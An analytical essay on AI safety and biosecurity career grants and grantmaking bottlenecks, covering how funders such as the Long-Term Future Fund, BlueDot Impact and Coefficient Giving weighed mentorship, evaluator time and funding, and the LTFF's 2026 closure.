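
Coefficient Giving describes four recipients of its career grants. One, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning, and now tests AI models for misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Another, Bryce Cai, planned to study technical AI safety but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and now works there full time on evaluations of AI systems. These examples show that career grants can help people enter the field, but not how often they do, because the funder selected them.

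Cai's account also shows why it matters what would have happened without the grant. He estimated that he would otherwise have moved into AI safety several months later. In the illustration, starting six months earlier is worth $50,000 and a whole career is worth $2 million, so a funder that credited the grant with his entire career would overstate its effect by a factor of 40.

Surveys of successful people have a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy based its 2021 outreach call partly on a survey of about 200 people whom its advisers considered promising, most of whom had recently made career changes that Open Philanthropy approved of. On average, they had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Zabel later reported that respondents gave groups 6 to 7% of the credit they gave all effective altruist sources for their current paths,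 and that most of this went to student groups. The survey can help identify what influenced people who entered the field, but not what fraction of a programme's participants did so.

BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants, a newer programme, pay people $20,000 to $200,000 to work full time on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026 the organisation had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, or about $63,000 each. If a successful career were worth $2 million, as in the illustration, three careers that would not otherwise have happened would cover the cost. If a career were worth a tenth as much, it would take 27, or almost a third of the grantees.

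BlueDot asks for more evidence at the start than Bergal did in 2020. Applicants must show that they have already started moving towards the field or have done strong similar work, and grantees send weekly updates. BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or doctorates, which it considers an indirect route for most people. Coefficient Giving still funds them, however, and Souly took one. In May 2026 the two organisations began several weeks of jointly reviewing applications to Coefficient Giving's programme.

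Any single grant is also less likely to decide whether a newcomer enters the field now that someone rejected by one funder has more places to apply. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the LTFF had been one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that other funders had set up large programmes for career transitions by the time the LTFF closed in 2026.

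## What limits the field, and how the answer changed as funding grew

### Projects, people and mentors

A grant can pay for a newcomer's time to learn, but it can't provide a mentor or a job afterwards. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 thread, Bergal described several bottlenecks in longtermist work, including AI safety. She saw too few projects with a real chance of success, and expected the field always to be somewhat short of really competent people who wanted to do the work. She also said that existing organisations lacked the mentors and management to take on inexperienced staff.

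The only remedy Bergal knew for this last shortage was to pay very good people to start organisations and become mentors. She was optimistic that the shortage would ease, because organisations knew about it and were working on it. She also wanted to try advertising specific, valuable projects that people could do without much mentoring, provided failure would not harm others.

Adam Gleave estimated in the same thread that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while mentoring new staff adequately. At that rate, an organisation of 20 people could add two to six a year, and a larger pool of good candidates would let it choose better people but not necessarily more of them. Gleave guessed that this growth, if sustained, would overtake the supply of new talent in three to seven years. He gave no data for either figure, and Bergal did not comment on the growth rate.

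Ozzie Gooen thought some kinds of organisation, such as an engineering group that collects data on biological risks, could grow much faster. Gooen argued that scarce funding encouraged founders to design organisations that worked well only when small. Gleave replied that new research fields are especially hard to expand because people learn research through something like an apprenticeship. Technology start-ups can grow quickly because they hire people who already know how to program.

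Bergal had some sympathy with Gooen. Elsewhere in the thread, she guessed that longtermists had modelled their movement on an academic field, which gains prestige slowly. She also guessed that it should become more like a technology company in many ways. She liked Gooen's idea of spending more on assistants and other help for existing researchers, and thought many altruistic people, herself included, were irrationally frugal. Vollmer warned that the hard part was finding good assistants, since more than half of those Vollmer had worked with took up more time than they saved.

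### A larger budget with the same bottleneck

In December 2020, Bergal guessed that the LTFF could spend $2 million over the next year without lowering its funding bar. It had been giving out about $500,000 a round, with three rounds a year. The latest round had brought unusually many good applications, and the fund would have spent more on it if it had not postponed two large decisions and several applicants had not found money elsewhere. She therefore allowed for $600,000 to $700,000 a round.

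On 29 March 2021 Bergal raised her estimate to between $4 million and $8 million. The fund was about to spend most of its balance on a single round, which she compared with the last similar one:

| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 91 | 129 |
| Average request | about $50,000 | about $80,000 |
| Median request | about $25,000 | about $50,000 |
| Grants | 13 | 20 to 30 expected |
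| Total | $875,150 | $1.5 million to $2 million expected |

Bergal thought the main cause was that more people had applied, not that the average application was much better. Some requests were larger because the projects were bigger or longer, but people were also asking for markedly higher salaries. Vollmer added that the fund had advertised more.

A rough calculation supports her belief that the bar had not fallen. Multiplying the number of applications by the average request gives about $4.6 million in 2019 and $10.3 million in 2021. The fund paid out 19% of the first sum and expected to pay 15 to 19% of the second, so the share it funded had not risen. But the bar could still have fallen if the advertising had attracted weaker applicants. Bergal based her belief on having followed every grant closely, and she thought the previous managers would have made similar decisions. She acknowledged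 that the team and its way of discussing grants had changed, and that one manager felt less on top of the round.

The day after her appeal, Bergal wrote that mentorship was still a bottleneck. She thought lots of people could probably do useful work, but only with resources and direction that the community lacked the capacity to give. The LTFF could offer some applicants one-off feedback, but she did not think it was well placed to mentor them. xccf suggested that people who apply to run their own projects need less direction than an organisation's employees. Bergal replied that organisations also pick self-directed people, and that she knew of employees and independent applicants who had benefited greatly from mentoring.

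A fund can be short of money while its field is short of mentors, because the two shortages affect different people. Suppose 100 people ask for $80,000 each, of whom 25 are ready to do good work and another 50 would be ready with a mentor. A fund with $1 million is short of money, because it could spend $2 million on the first 25. But a fund with $6 million still has only 25 good proposals until someone trains the other 50. Higher salaries also let a fund spend more without adding any research. If the same 25 people ask for $100,000 each, the fund can spend $2.5 million on the same work.

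### Easier applications and fewer public reports

Rolling applications and optional public reports, two of the changes Bergal made as chair, helped the fund reach more people who were ready for a grant. When the fund took applications in rounds, someone who missed a deadline could wait months for the next one and might take another job in the meantime. According to Bergal, other funders missed some of these proposals because they also had fixed deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. Rolling applications were harder on the fund's part-time managers, who had been able to plan around one busy stretch in each round but now had to track many separate deadlines and work steady hours all year.

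Bergal made public reports optional after several people said they had not applied because they did not want one. Someone might worry about future employers, for example, or need money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to be a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought the benefits of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency. According to the LTFF's May 2021 grant report, the fund could already make anonymous grants or refer applicants to private donors in some cases. But a publicly announced option could also reach people who would never have asked for an exception.

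Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the LTFF recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. A commenter on Bergal's 2023 reflections argued that this secrecy hurt the LTFF more than it would hurt a funder with a few large backers, because the LTFF's own donors also lost the information. Bergal had not discussed the effect on fundraising when she defended the change. Her case depends on how many good applicants the old rule had put off. The 11% figure does not measure this, since some of those grantees would presumably have applied anyway.

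### What the growth in grants shows

The fund grew enormously in the two years after these changes began. Bergal gave the totals in her August 2023 reflections, and the last two rows follow from them:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total given | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

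If the fund had kept its 2020 acceptance rate, it would have made about 141 grants in the later period instead of 263. It could have made the other 122 because it lowered its bar, because it had better applicants, or both.

The acceptance rate isn't enough to distinguish these because it also depends on who applies. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round but only twice as many good ones, probably because of better outreach. With a fixed bar, its acceptance rate would have fallen by a third. The rate could also rise under a fixed bar if rolling applications and optional reports attracted strong applicants who had previously stayed away.

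The average grant size is no better a measure, because it depends on salaries and project length. A fairer test would have the same managers score a mix of old and new applications without knowing when each arrived. Bergal wrote in 2023 that she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's decisions had declined, but she did not report such a comparison.

### Too few hours to evaluate

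Gleave had called the managers' time a bottleneck in 2020, and Vollmer had thought this was probably the main limit on the LTFF's growth. By early 2023 the fund was receiving about 17 applications a week. Its managers generally worked on them for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs, and Bergal suspected their hours were falling. Because the fund had no formal management, she found it hard to count on anyone, including herself, to meet deadlines.

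From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. Bergal calculated a mean wait of 54 days over the fund's whole history. She warned that the mean was very unstable, but the large gap suggests that a few people waited extremely long. She apologised for giving applicants false expectations and changed the form to tell people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too.

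Her own role caused part of the delay, because most decisions waited for her second opinion and she spent more time on each one when the main evaluator was new. The managers also discussed grants with each other much less. In her words, the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made all this worse. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major funders of longtermist projects. When that money disappeared, more people applied to the LTFF, and the drop in overall funding made each decision harder and raised its stakes. At least one manager was also overwhelmed with work on the aftermath.

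By September 2023 the LTFF was short of money as well as time. Linchuan Zhang explained in the second question-and-answer thread that the fund was holding applications that met its old bar but not its new, higher bar, while it waited for donations or tried to find the applicants another funder. Both delayed its answers. More money would therefore have saved some of the evaluators' time.

A reader asked in that thread why Open Philanthropy did not fund the best of these projects itself. Bergal, speaking for herself, replied that many grantmakers there, including her, were "extremely capacity-constrained". Only one person worked full time on grants for technical AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had no open call for object-level work in the field. She therefore warned against assuming that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

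Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half. That is roughly 55 grants per person at Open Philanthropy and 170 at the LTFF. But Zhang estimated that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants were 10 to 20 times as large on average, so its staff had reason to spend longer on each.

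### Expertise or time

Bergal thought the LTFF could hire more managers, find a full-time chair or go back to grant rounds, but doubted that lowering the standard for new managers would help. Rebecca Kagan, who had left the fund after the FTX collapse, disagreed, arguing on 3 August 2023 that the LTFF should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. In Kagan's view, busy managers relied on their personal networks, which made it easy to fund people they already knew of but led them to miss promising outsiders. They also favoured individuals over ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess. Kagan thought a fair number of people could do the job well with enough time and support, but acknowledged that she had not done the hiring and might be wrong.

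Joel Becker, another commenter, asked why the fund did not put less weight on expertise. Bergal replied on 5 August that weaker evaluators had sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought were really good, or had missed a reason a grant would be bad. She could not quickly tell which of their summaries to trust, so she felt she had to read the full applications herself.

Adding people can slow a fund down if the chair has to reread each application. Suppose the chair has five hours a week for second opinions. At ten minutes each, the chair can check 30 applications, well above the 17 that were arriving. If rereading each one takes 40 minutes, the chair can check only seven.

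Becker suggested training junior managers to spot possible harms, so that senior managers would check only the riskier grants. A commenter from SoGive, a charity that had run its own grants programme, reported that its senior staff rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior colleague would have rejected. Someone from the LTFF's side replied that SoGive had handled only 26 applicants, compared with about 1,000 a year at the LTFF, and that the LTFF had tried junior managers with mixed success.

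Bergal's experience is good evidence against adding weaker part-time managers under an overloaded chair. It is less relevant to Kagan's proposal, which was for people with more time, training and support. Bergal was confident that lower standards would lead to worse grants, but accepted that faster decisions might be worth some loss of quality. Her standards also left her with few candidates. She wanted expert managers, but she was not convinced that people doing good direct work should also take on grantmaking, and she admitted that this doubt had made her bad at recruiting them.

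Her doubts about weaker hires were a change of mind, since she wrote that she had once been more hopeful about hiring them as a solution. She also qualified her support for rolling applications. In a comment from around September 2023, she wrote that the LTFF should go back to application rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, in particular a chair, within a few months. She still believed that rolling applications brought in good grants, but she doubted that the fund could keep up with them. Her higher spending estimate in 2021 and the shortage of money in 2023 reflected changes in who applied and how much money was available, and neither required a new view of what the field lacked.

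### More money than grantmakers

By 2026 large funders had more money than they could easily give away. In May, Coefficient Giving published an appeal for more AI grantmakers. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. It said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. It had also extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. One of Bergal's colleagues wrote the appeal to recruit applicants, and so had reason to stress the importance of the job. It is not evidence of Bergal's own opinion.

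One commenter doubted that evaluation could be the obstacle, and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The notice's author answered that some organisations were trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its bar, and others were waiting for staff to review them. Only the last group reflects a shortage of evaluators. Giving all five organisations the full amount would take $50 million, or 5% of the year's expected grants. The new staff would spend much of their time identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

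When EA Funds announced later in 2026 that the LTFF was closing, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, disagreed that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well. He was more concerned with the field's ability to notice and act on important ideas that others had overlooked. He also defended the part-time system that Bergal had found hard to run. He argued that people who spend most of their week on research or running organisations develop deeper judgment than full-time grantmakers, although he agreed that dedicated staff are better at getting through many small grants.

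Parikh also said the fund was closing because its managers had found work that seemed more valuable, and because unusual grants created legal and reputational risks for its parent charity. The managers planned to direct about three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, to existing applications and other longtermist projects, and to use the rest to help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

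The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its successor has a full-time team and plans to publish regular reports on its grants, with private grants included only in the totals. EA Funds presented the successor as a new fund because the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgment of particular people. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, also treated it as new and declined to apply its assessment of the LTFF to it.

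The launch announcement argued that organisations were now the scarce resource. Many courses, fellowships and grants find and train people, but far fewer programmes help start organisations that could employ them. The announcement cited an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, and proposed preparing for this with small, early grants. The new fund was seeking donations for this kind of work, so it stood to benefit if readers accepted the argument.

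Still, the proposal resembles Bergal's 2020 remedy of paying very good people to start organisations and become mentors. If established organisations can grow by only 10 to 30% a year, new ones are an obvious way to create more jobs. But each new organisation also needs a capable founder and people who can train its staff. Although a first grant of $25,000 can make it easier for such people to try, it doesn't increase their number.
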